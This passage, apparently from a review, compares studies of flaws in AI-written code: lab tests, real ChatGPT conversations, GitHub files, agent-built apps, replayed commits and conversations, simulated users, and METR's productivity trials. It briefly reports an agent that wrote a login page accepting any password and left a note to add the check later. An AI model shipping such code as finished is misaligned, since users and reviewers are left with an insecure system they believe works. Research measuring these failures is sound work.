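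Realistic prompts did make flagged code much rarer overall. OpenGrep flagged code in 1,562 conversations, which is 3.2% of the 48,391 that the paper uses as the total for this count, or 1.9% of all 82,843. Most conversations never involved a hash function or a database, so ChatGPT had few chances to make the mistakes that the rules can detect. The low overall rate is therefore weak evidence of how well ChatGPT handles passwords when asked to.

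Even for a single kind of code, the rates differ from those in the laboratory. OpenGrep flagged 6% of the SQL conversations, whereas 8 of the 12 unsubscribe functions in the 2021 test were vulnerable. Many real SQL requests may involve no untrusted input, in which case inserting values directly into the command does less harm. OpenGrep's patterns also miss flaws that depend on context, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds.

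In the conversations, ChatGPT's Python code referred to 1,984 different add-on packages, 285 of which (14.4%) did not exist. An attacker can publish malicious code under one of these names and wait for someone to install it. Until someone publishes a package under that name, the program stops with an error when it runs. Developers who try the code will usually notice the error, even if they don't realize that the model invented the package, so this flaw should be much rarer in committed code than in raw output.

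### Code that developers kept

Researchers studying accepted code have mostly relied on files in which developers credited a tool. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, by Fu, Liang and colleagues, covers 733 such files ("snippets" in the paper), including 672 to which Copilot had contributed. The researchers ran two static analysers on each file, CodeQL and one made for the language, and removed false alarms by hand. They found 628 weaknesses in 200 of the 733 files (27.3%). Most of the projects were small and had few users.

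The most common weakness, with 114 cases, was the use of random numbers that an attacker could predict. This is serious in a program that creates passwords, but Fu and colleagues found it especially often in games, where a predictable dice roll usually harms nobody. Khanmohammadi and colleagues counted only security-sensitive uses of random numbers in ChatGPT's code, and fewer than 1% of the conversations qualified. The 27.3% might be noticeably lower under the same rule.

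Schreiber and Tippe used only CodeQL in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. They collected about 7,700 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files, over 90% of them credited to ChatGPT, and could analyze 7,117. They found weaknesses from the CWE catalogue in 861 of those (12.1%). The rate for Copilot's Python files was 18.5%, while Fu and colleagues found weaknesses in 29.5% of their Python files, most of which also came from Copilot. Fu and colleagues also used a second scanner, which could account for much of that difference.

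A model also may not have written all the flawed lines. Schreiber and Tippe treated everything after the crediting comment as AI-written, and in half of the flawed files the first flaw was at least 43 lines below that comment. A more basic limitation is that neither study has human code for comparison, so they can't show whether 12.1% or 27.3% is unusual for small projects on GitHub.

Mao and colleagues compared AI-written code with earlier human code from the same projects. Overall, the AI-written code had fewer CodeQL alerts per thousand lines (10.04 against 13.56) and almost the same number of high-risk alerts (0.514 against 0.52), but there were opposite results in different programming languages.

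| Language | More alerts of all kinds | More high-risk alerts |
|---|---|---|
| C | AI-written code | AI-written code |
| C#, JavaScript | About equal | AI-written code |
| Ruby | Human code | AI-written code |
| TypeScript | Human code | About equal |
| C++, Java, Python | Human code | Human code |

A Python team and a C team could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same study. The differences between languages may come from the models or from what developers use the models for in each language. High-risk alerts are rare, at about one per 2,000 lines, so the results for the less common languages could be based on few cases.

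The kinds of alert also differed slightly. AI-written code had proportionally more problems with error handling, such as detecting an error but not handling it. Human-written code contained more passwords and access keys written directly into the program. A model doesn't normally have access to a developer's real keys, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that models handle keys more safely.

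### Applications that agents wrote almost alone

Developers who credit a tool in a comment have usually fitted its code into a larger project, and may have read it closely. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) examined projects where this was much less likely. The researchers searched GitHub for applications built with Claude Code or Lovable, a service that creates websites from descriptions. They kept only those in which an agent had made the first commit and at least 90% of all commits, and had written at least 90% of the lines. Of the 9,041 that remained, 984 were publicly accessible web applications, and the researchers audited a random sample of 200.

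The researchers first had two coding agents, rather than a conventional scanner, audit every application. Each agent used two sets of security instructions, and together they produced 11,150 reports. Merging duplicates and excluding flaws that an agent hadn't introduced left 2,125 candidates. Another agent tried to confirm each candidate with a harmless attack, and two of the researchers then checked those that remained. They accepted 1,186 flaws, or 56% of the candidates.

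The researchers found at least one flaw in 182 of the 200 applications (91.0%) and rated about two thirds of the flaws as high or critical. The largest category was broken access control, which lets people see or change things they shouldn't. In one application, the agent had written a login page that accepted any password, with a note to add the check later. More than half of the flaws broke a rule that the user had probably never stated, such as scrambling passwords before storing them.

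This seems to contradict Mao and colleagues' finding that AI-written code is no worse than human code. Lighter review is a plausible explanation. Half of the applications Deng and colleagues collected took less than nine days from first commit to last, which leaves little time for careful reading. Lighter review would also fit the results from SWE-chat, where commits that agents wrote almost alone had more security findings per line. But Deng and colleagues didn't measure how much review the applications received, and they had no human-written applications for comparison. The detection method could also explain much of the contrast.

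A static analyser can detect a dangerous command, but it usually can't determine who should be allowed to open a page. Improper access control made up 2% of the weaknesses Fu and colleagues found with scanners, compared with 29% for broken access control in the audit. Their files included games and small utilities, which often have no user accounts, so program type may explain part of the difference. Scanners would still miss many of the flaws that were most common in the audited applications.

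### Why the percentages can't be compared

The studies differ in what they divide by and in what they accept as a flaw.

| Study | Prompts | Code | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues | Artificial | Raw | Programs with the one weakness under test | 40% |
| Veracode | Artificial | Raw | Tasks that produced vulnerable code | 44% |
| *WildCode Revisited* | Real | Raw | Conversations with code that matched an insecure pattern | 1.9% or 3.2% |
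| Fu and colleagues | Real | Accepted | Files with a weakness that people had checked | 27.3% |
| Schreiber and Tippe | Real | Accepted | Files with an alert that matched the CWE catalogue | 12.1% |
| Mao and colleagues | Real | Accepted | Alerts of every kind | 10.04 per 1,000 lines |
| Deng and colleagues | Real | Accepted, probably after little review | Applications with a confirmed flaw | 91.0% |

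Schreiber and Tippe's results show that the same code and scanner can produce very different headline figures, depending on which alerts are counted. CodeQL reported something in 46.4% of the files, but only 12.1% had a weakness from the catalogue. Many of the alerts were recommendations about quality, most of them for unused code.

The choice of denominator matters as much. Khanmohammadi and colleagues flagged 581 pieces of C and C++ code for using functions known to cause memory errors, and gave a rate of 14.85%. Dividing 581 by the 3,911 conversations that contained C or C++ code gives that rate, while dividing by the 7,526 pieces of code in those conversations gives 7.7%.

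Longer programs also have more room for flaws. The audited applications look worse as they grow if we count flaws per application, and better if we count flaws per line:

| Lines of code | Applications | Flaws per application | Flaws per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 | 15 | 2.13 | 0.85 |
| 5,000 to 8,000 | 78 | 4.31 | 0.67 |
| 8,000 to 20,000 | 83 | 6.28 | 0.53 |
| Over 20,000 | 24 | 12.38 | 0.22 |

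Overall, the audit found 0.41 flaws per thousand lines, less than the 0.514 high-risk alerts that Mao and colleagues counted in AI-written code. This difference doesn't show that the audited applications were safer, because Deng and colleagues counted only flaws they judged exploitable, while Mao and colleagues counted alerts whether or not anyone had confirmed them.

The 91% is less surprising given the size of the applications, which averaged about 14,500 lines. If people wrote applications of that size with a tenth as many flaws per line, scattered at random, about 45% would still contain at least one. Without a human comparison, a high share of flawed applications could be due to their length as much as to who wrote them.

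Average severity can mislead in another way. Khanmohammadi and colleagues gave 1,126 of the real prompts to five newer models, scored each flaw 5, 3 or 1 by severity, and divided the total by the number of flaws. A program with one severe flaw would score 5. Adding nine minor flaws would lower its score to 1.4, even though the program would be less secure. The measure can show that a model's flaws are milder on average, but not that there are fewer of them.

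Rates per line have a similar problem. Schreiber and Tippe report one security weakness per 1,739 lines of Copilot's Python code and one per 399 lines of ChatGPT's, which makes Copilot look far safer. But dividing their published total of lines by their total of weaknesses gives one per 163 lines for Copilot and one per 229 for ChatGPT, which makes ChatGPT look safer. Schreiber and Tippe may have calculated a rate for each file and then averaged those rates, which would give long files with many flaws no more weight than short ones.

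Comparing rates from different studies is riskier still. CodeQL raised about 13.2 alerts per thousand lines in Schreiber and Tippe's files. That is almost the same as the 13.56 Mao and colleagues found in human code, and well above the 10.04 they found in AI-written code. But the sets of files differ in language, age and method of selection, so the similar rates don't show that AI-written and human code are alike. Mao and colleagues' own comparison is more useful because they ran the same scanner on both kinds of code from the same projects.

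### Structure and style

Researchers disagree about code structure much as they do about security. Mao and colleagues measured 77 properties of the code, including length, nesting, the number of loops and the links between functions. For most of the structural properties, they found either a very small difference between AI-written and human code or no statistically significant one. They contrast this with laboratory comparisons that reported larger differences, including Cotroneo and colleagues' *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025).

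Mao and colleagues measure differences with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which reflects how much individual pieces of code vary. One of the larger structural differences was in C++, where human-written classes (templates for a program's objects) built on more layers of other classes, on average, than AI-written ones did, with a d of 0.223. If both groups followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen human-written class would have more layers than a randomly chosen AI-written one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

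With so much data, statistical significance is weak evidence of a large difference. Mao and colleagues had 36,855 AI-written functions and similar units, and 65,391 human ones. If these were all independent, even an effect size (d) of about 0.013 would be significant at the 5% level. A reader who saw only that most of the differences were significant might think the two kinds of code were easy to tell apart.

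Mao and colleagues suggest that the laboratory differences shrink because developers revise a model's code until it fits the project. That is plausible, but their method alone could produce a similar result. They matched each piece of AI-written code with human code of nearly the same length, so the similar lengths don't show whether models tend to write longer or shorter functions than people do for the same task. Matching on length also removes one source of difference in the number of loops and conditions, since longer functions tend to have more of both.

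Researchers could separate the two explanations by collecting raw AI output for requests from the same projects and matching it with human code in the same way. If the differences stayed small, the matching would be the likelier cause, and if they grew, the developers' revisions would probably matter. Neither Mao and colleagues' data nor a laboratory comparison is enough to separate them alone, because the two differ in both code and method.

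Some differences in style were larger. Apart from the CodeQL results, Mao and colleagues found duplicated text in 27.6% of human lines and 14.3% of AI-written lines, with most of the copies in other files. They had chosen up to two human pieces for each AI-written one, which makes copies easier to find, but human code still had more duplication when they used only one. AI-written files also contained more comments.

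Both habits could affect the security comparison. If someone copies a function with an alert into three files, the scanner reports the alert in each one. Comments lower the alert rate if the line count includes them. Adding 100 lines of comments to code with 10 alerts in 1,000 lines would reduce the rate from 10 to 9.1 alerts per 1,000 lines without making the program safer.

### Does the 40% carry over to real projects?

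About 40% of the test programs were vulnerable, but that rate doesn't apply to AI-written code in projects. Pearce and colleagues built every test scenario around a known weakness, so the scenarios were riskier than real requests. For example, only about 1.2% of the ChatGPT conversations with code involved SQL.

It also requires today's models to fail as often as Copilot did in 2021. On risky tasks, the failure rates are still fairly close, despite five years of progress. Models fail 44% of Veracode's tests on average, and even the newest ones usually leave the flaw in on Kabanov's harder tasks. But these tests use different tasks from the 2021 study, so the similar percentages don't show that models haven't improved.

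For the two kinds of study to find the same flaw rates, developers would also have to keep flawed and sound code equally often and repair none of it. Nobody has measured whether they did so with the code in these studies. Careful selection could explain the lower rates in accepted files, but easier requests could also produce them without any selection.

Finally, "vulnerable" would have to mean the same thing in both kinds of study. Pearce and colleagues checked each short program for one weakness, while a scan of a project checks much longer files for many. Because of this difference, the figure for real projects could be higher or lower than 40%. The figure was 91% for whole applications that agents wrote almost alone.

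The laboratory result supports the narrower claim that a model asked for security-sensitive code often uses an unsafe method unless something directs it to a safer one. A developer who has just received an unsubscribe function should check how it handles the email address, regardless of the average for the whole project.

### Do fewer alerts mean that models write safer code?

Mao and colleagues counted alerts, many of which are not security flaws, so it would also be a mistake to conclude from their result that models write safer code than people. Unused variables and unreachable code accounted for 44.6% of the alerts in AI-written code and 51.0% of those in human code. If these shares apply to the overall rates, such code explains about 2.4 of the 3.5 alerts per thousand lines that separate the two groups, or almost 70%. The gap nearly disappears for high-risk alerts.

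The conclusion also assumes that the scanner finds flaws equally well in both kinds of code. Suppose it detects half of the flaws in human-written code but only a quarter of those in AI-written code, because models more often omit a check that no rule covers. Equal numbers of alerts would then mean that the AI-written code had twice as many flaws. These numbers are invented and may be far from the truth, but the worry is reasonable because the audited applications had missing access controls.

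Even a perfect scanner would examine only the code that developers accepted into a repository, not everything the models wrote. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their results reflect the "combined effect of model behavior and human integration".

A fair comparison would also require people and models to have done similar work. The human code came from the same projects, but it was older, and the researchers matched it to the AI code by length and location, not by purpose. Developers seem to have used AI for particular kinds of change. AI-assisted commits touched fewer files than human ones, and a smaller share of them fell in the 30 days before a release (62% against 69%). If developers gave models the simpler jobs and wrote the delicate parts themselves, the models' code would have fewer alerts even if models were no better at avoiding security flaws. To find out who writes safer code,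 researchers would have to give people and models the same tasks and examine everything each produced.

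## Replayed work and randomised trials

Researchers can give people and models the same task by restoring a project to its state before a developer's change and having a model make that change. They can replay a single commit this way, or a whole conversation, with a language model standing in for the developer. They can also keep real developers and vary only the tool, either by showing the developers two models' suggestions side by side or by deciding at random when they may use AI.

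| Design | What comes from real work | What remains artificial or selected |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed commits | Tasks and surrounding code | The prompt, and the absence of anyone to correct the code |
| Replayed conversations | Opening requests and the user's goals | The user's later messages |
| Live comparison in an editor | Tasks, prompts and the developer's choice | Who takes part |
| Randomised trials | Developers' choices and edits, and sometimes their tasks | Who takes part and which tasks they bring |

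### Replaying commits

In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) replayed 212 commits from eight open-source C projects, including the video software FFmpeg. Most were bug fixes with a median length of four lines. Each model received the old version of the file, the name of the function, and the original commit message as its request. It had one attempt.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and two small models that run on a laptop. The scores are therefore weak evidence about current agents, which can also search a project and run its tests. The researchers had a test suite for 157 of the 212 commits, and two PhD students judged the code for all 212.

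| Model | Passed the tests | Failed the tests | Didn't compile or couldn't be tested | Correct on inspection (of 212) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 124 | 19 | 14 | 69 (33%) |
| Qwen3-Coder | 77 | 21 | 59 | 48 (23%) |
| Ministral3 | 84 | 33 | 40 | 34 (16%) |

Qwen3-Coder's figures are somewhat too low, because 14 commits involved files too long for the researchers' laptop.

Passing the tests was weak evidence that a patch was correct in this study. In the seven projects with test suites, the students judged only 60 of GPT-4o's patches correct, so at least 64 of the 124 that passed were wrong. Many of the original commits had no test for the bug they fixed, so a model could pass by changing nothing. SWE-bench avoids this problem by requiring such a test.

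Replay removes one cause of disagreement, since the projects needed these changes and nobody designed them to expose a weakness. The prompts are less realistic because developers write commit messages after solving the problem, so a message can give away the answer. In one message, the developer identified the correct element as "the one at index p", but GPT-4o still got the fix wrong. Another message read only "Fix a use after free" (using memory that the program has already released), and all three models failed.

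The researchers also chose only commits that had clear messages and changed a single function, and a project had accepted every one. Some may have been in the models' training data. GPT-4o solved 7 of 45 FFmpeg commits from before its training cutoff and 3 of 30 from after it, a difference too small to show whether memorisation helped.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) replayed much larger changes in *When Coding Agents Outpace Review*. Their 43 tasks come from enterprise software and have a median of 1,465 changed lines. The original developers had told an agent what they wanted over several messages, and the researchers merged each conversation into one document. The new agents therefore started with clarifications that the original agent received only later.

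Experts approved 750 acceptance criteria, and a language model judged the code against them. GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 78.1 points out of 100 but fully satisfied only 6 of the 43 requests (14.0%). The changes the developers had originally accepted averaged 98.35 points. Eight models averaged 75.0 points on tasks where less than a quarter of the criteria had to be inferred from the document, and 56.8 where more than half did. The size of the change had little effect on the scores. As in *RealSWE*, unstated requirements were a major obstacle, and the agents had no user to point out what was missing.

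### Replaying conversations

When researchers replay a developer's session with a new agent, a language model plays the user and replies to each of the agent's turns, because the developer's old messages may not fit the new agent's work. Suppose the original agent wrote an unsubscribe function that crashed on malformed addresses, and the developer's second message complained about the crash. If the new agent's function doesn't crash, that message no longer makes sense.

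For *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) turned 109 of 11,260 recorded sessions into tasks, 48 of them from SWE-chat. A simulated user has a list of the original user's later requests and the conditions that prompted them, and either sends a message or stays silent.

Claude Opus 4.8 solved the most tasks (63%) and needed the fewest corrections, about 1.4 per task. MiniMax-2.7 solved the fewest (40%) and needed about 2.2. Counting corrections measures extra work that a pass rate leaves out.

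However, fewer than 1% of the sessions became tasks. The researchers needed public projects, clear goals and results they could check, and they excluded sessions in which a person had written most of the final change. Excluding those sessions probably removed some of the agents' worst failures, in which the developer gave up on the agent and did the work alone.

In *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) took 75 tasks from existing benchmarks and gave the full description of each to a simulated user, who opens with a vague request, inspects the agent's files and reveals the requirements gradually. The hidden tests and other grading stayed the same, so the difference in results from the ordinary version shows the effect of the conversation.

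The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved. The neutral user explains the requirements when asked. The demanding user is terse and reveals them a few at a time, like the most common type of user in SWE-chat.

| Model | Full description at the start | Neutral user | Demanding user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7 | 29.3 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0 | 29.3 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3 | 17.3 | 14.7 |
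| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3 | 13.3 | 14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 20.0 |

For the two best models, most of the loss occurred even with the neutral user, so the demanding user's manner explains only a small part of it. While adding later requirements, agents often forgot earlier ones or made technical mistakes. A follow-up message can supply details missing from a sparse first request, but these results suggest that it doesn't fully make up for their omission.

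The choice of simulated user also affects the comparison between models. In the last column, Claude Opus 4.7 played the user. When GPT-5.5 played the user instead, Opus 4.8's score rose to 30.7% and GPT-5.5's fell to 24.0%, which reversed their ranking. With only 75 tasks, some of this change may be due to chance. About 12% of the causes the researchers assigned to failed runs were requirements the simulated user had never mentioned.

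*SWE-Journey* (2026) bases four types of simulated user on real interactions but generates the tasks automatically, so neither the users' messages nor the tasks come directly from real work.

### Checking simulated users against real ones

Wu and colleagues tested whether people could tell the study's simulated users from real ones. Four annotators saw pairs of sessions and chose the one they thought had a real user. They picked the simulated user in 46% of 312 judgments (95% confidence interval 40.5% to 51.6%), so they did not do significantly better than chance at the 5% level.

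A simulated user can sound convincing but react to different things than a real user would. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) tested for this by identifying actions that real users had objected to in 89 recorded sessions, then telling one agent to repeat those actions and another to avoid them. If the simulated user reacts to the same things as the real one, the second agent should complete more of the work with fewer messages.

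The second agent won 55.6% of the comparisons with SWE-Together's simulated user and 50.6% with a version of SWE-INTERACT's. Neither result was significantly different from 50%. It won 66.3% with the researchers' own simulated user, which models why a user made each request.

The simulated users also made different errors. In 96.1% of replays, SWE-Together's simulated user let the agent continue at least once where the real user had stepped in. SWE-INTERACT's simulated user asked for work that the real user never wanted in 70.2% of replays, and the researchers' own simulated user did so in 52.2%. A language model assigned these labels, so they are approximate. But SWE-Together's correction counts may be too low if its simulated user is this passive.

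Kim, Wu and Kim also had 16 developers read replays of their own sessions. The developers marked 49% of the simulated messages as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as unlike them. Some found their simulated selves too formal or too insistent on one point.

### When the user changes the code

All these simulated users can only send messages. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* that some changes to the project came from the user in 59.0% of SWE-chat sessions. Their benchmark, SWE-Touch, adds such changes to 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. While the agent works, a simulated user edits about seven lines of nearby code, up to three times, and sends a message about the edit.

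The researchers built the edits to conflict with the task, so even the correct human fix fails the tests with an edit in place. Across nine models, these edits lowered the average success rate by 7.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5 lost 1.3 points and Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. MiniMax M2.7 fell from third place to eighth. Among runs that failed on tasks the model had previously solved, 63.3% ended with the user's conflicting code still active.

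Interruption alone doesn't explain the loss, because small edits that fitted the task changed the average by only 0.1 points. But the 7.7-point loss isn't an estimate for daily work, because nobody has measured how often developers' real edits conflict with what they asked for. An agent that keeps the user's code may also be making a reasonable choice. If a developer changes the unsubscribe function halfway through a task, they may have changed their mind, and the best response could be to ask, but SWE-Touch scores only the final code.

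### Letting developers choose between models

Simulation is unnecessary if real developers compare models while they work. Copilot Arena, an early example, was a free extension for the Visual Studio Code editor that showed two models' completions for the same unfinished code. Accepting one counted as a vote for it. In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) report 11,604 votes from 1,642 users on ten now-obsolete models.

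This design uses real requests while still giving both models the same prompt. The resulting ranking barely correlated with the rankings from three fixed benchmarks (−0.15 to 0.10, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse). It was closer to a ranking from people's votes on coding answers in a chat window (0.62). With ten models, though, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so a moderate relation with the benchmarks is still possible.

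The votes also measure first impressions. The median vote came seven seconds after the completions appeared, too soon to run the code or look for a hidden flaw. Developers could decline both completions, and the extension served over 4.5 million suggestions, so the votes cover a small and possibly unusual part of their work.

A newer leaderboard, Agent Arena, ranks coding agents using real users' sessions. Kim, Wu and Kim compared its ranking of five models with three other rankings. Their own replays agreed with Agent Arena on the order of nine of the ten pairs of models, and SWE-Together agreed on eight. DeepSWE, a benchmark without a user, agreed less closely. This fits the idea that simulated users make a ranking more realistic, but the comparison covers only five models, and the first two results differ by one pair.

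### Randomised trials of security and maintenance

Randomised trials assign access to AI at random, either by developer or by task. On average, the groups then differ only in that access, so neither systematically has more careful developers or easier tasks. Participants still choose, edit and reject code themselves.

Two trials published in 2023 reached different conclusions about the security of code written with AI assistants. Perry and colleagues gave 47 people five security-related tasks, such as encrypting text, in Python, JavaScript and C. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval and colleagues asked 58 students to program a shopping list in C. Students with an assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than students without one.

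The tasks are a likely reason for the difference. Perry and colleagues chose problems where an assistant can suggest a working but insecure method. The shopping-list task required careful memory handling, which students often get wrong on their own, so the assistant had less room to make the code worse. The trials were also small, and both used versions of OpenAI's Codex model from that period. Neither shows what would happen with a current agent or after a maintainer's review.

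Borg and colleagues (2025) tested a later stage in *Echoes of AI*, with 151 participants who were mostly professional developers. The first group added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI and some without. Other developers then extended the resulting code without AI. Those given AI-assisted code did not differ significantly from the rest in how long they took or in the quality of their work. This is a more direct test of whether a stranger can work with the code than whether its lines survive in a repository, but it covers only one application and one round of changes.

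### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR's speed trials used developers' own tasks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers brought 246 tasks from mature projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks with AI took 19% longer, although the developers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24% and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%.

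METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), METR says the data are an unreliable guide to the true effect, mainly because developers increasingly refused to work without AI.

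Some developers declined to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose, for example, that 100 tasks would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, 70 of them would take 9.5 hours each and 30 would take two hours each, saving 27.5% of the total time. If developers held back those 30 tasks, the measured saving would be only 5%.

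The comparison in that example is still fair for the 70 remaining tasks, because developers held the others back before random assignment. The trial gives the right answer for those 70, but they are not representative of all the tasks. Dropping tasks after assignment is worse, because the two groups may no longer be alike. Some of METR's developers also did this, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

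Measuring time was also harder than in the first trial. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running. Others wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, so the times didn't always cover equivalent work.

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them up to eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This doesn't contradict Hua's finding of no clear change in merge rates, because Hua measured a different outcome and used the newer Opus 4.8 for comparison.

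A fixed task prevents participants from holding back the work where AI would help most. But the result then depends on a task that METR chose, and reducing a script's running time is a clearer target for an agent than most requests in a real project.
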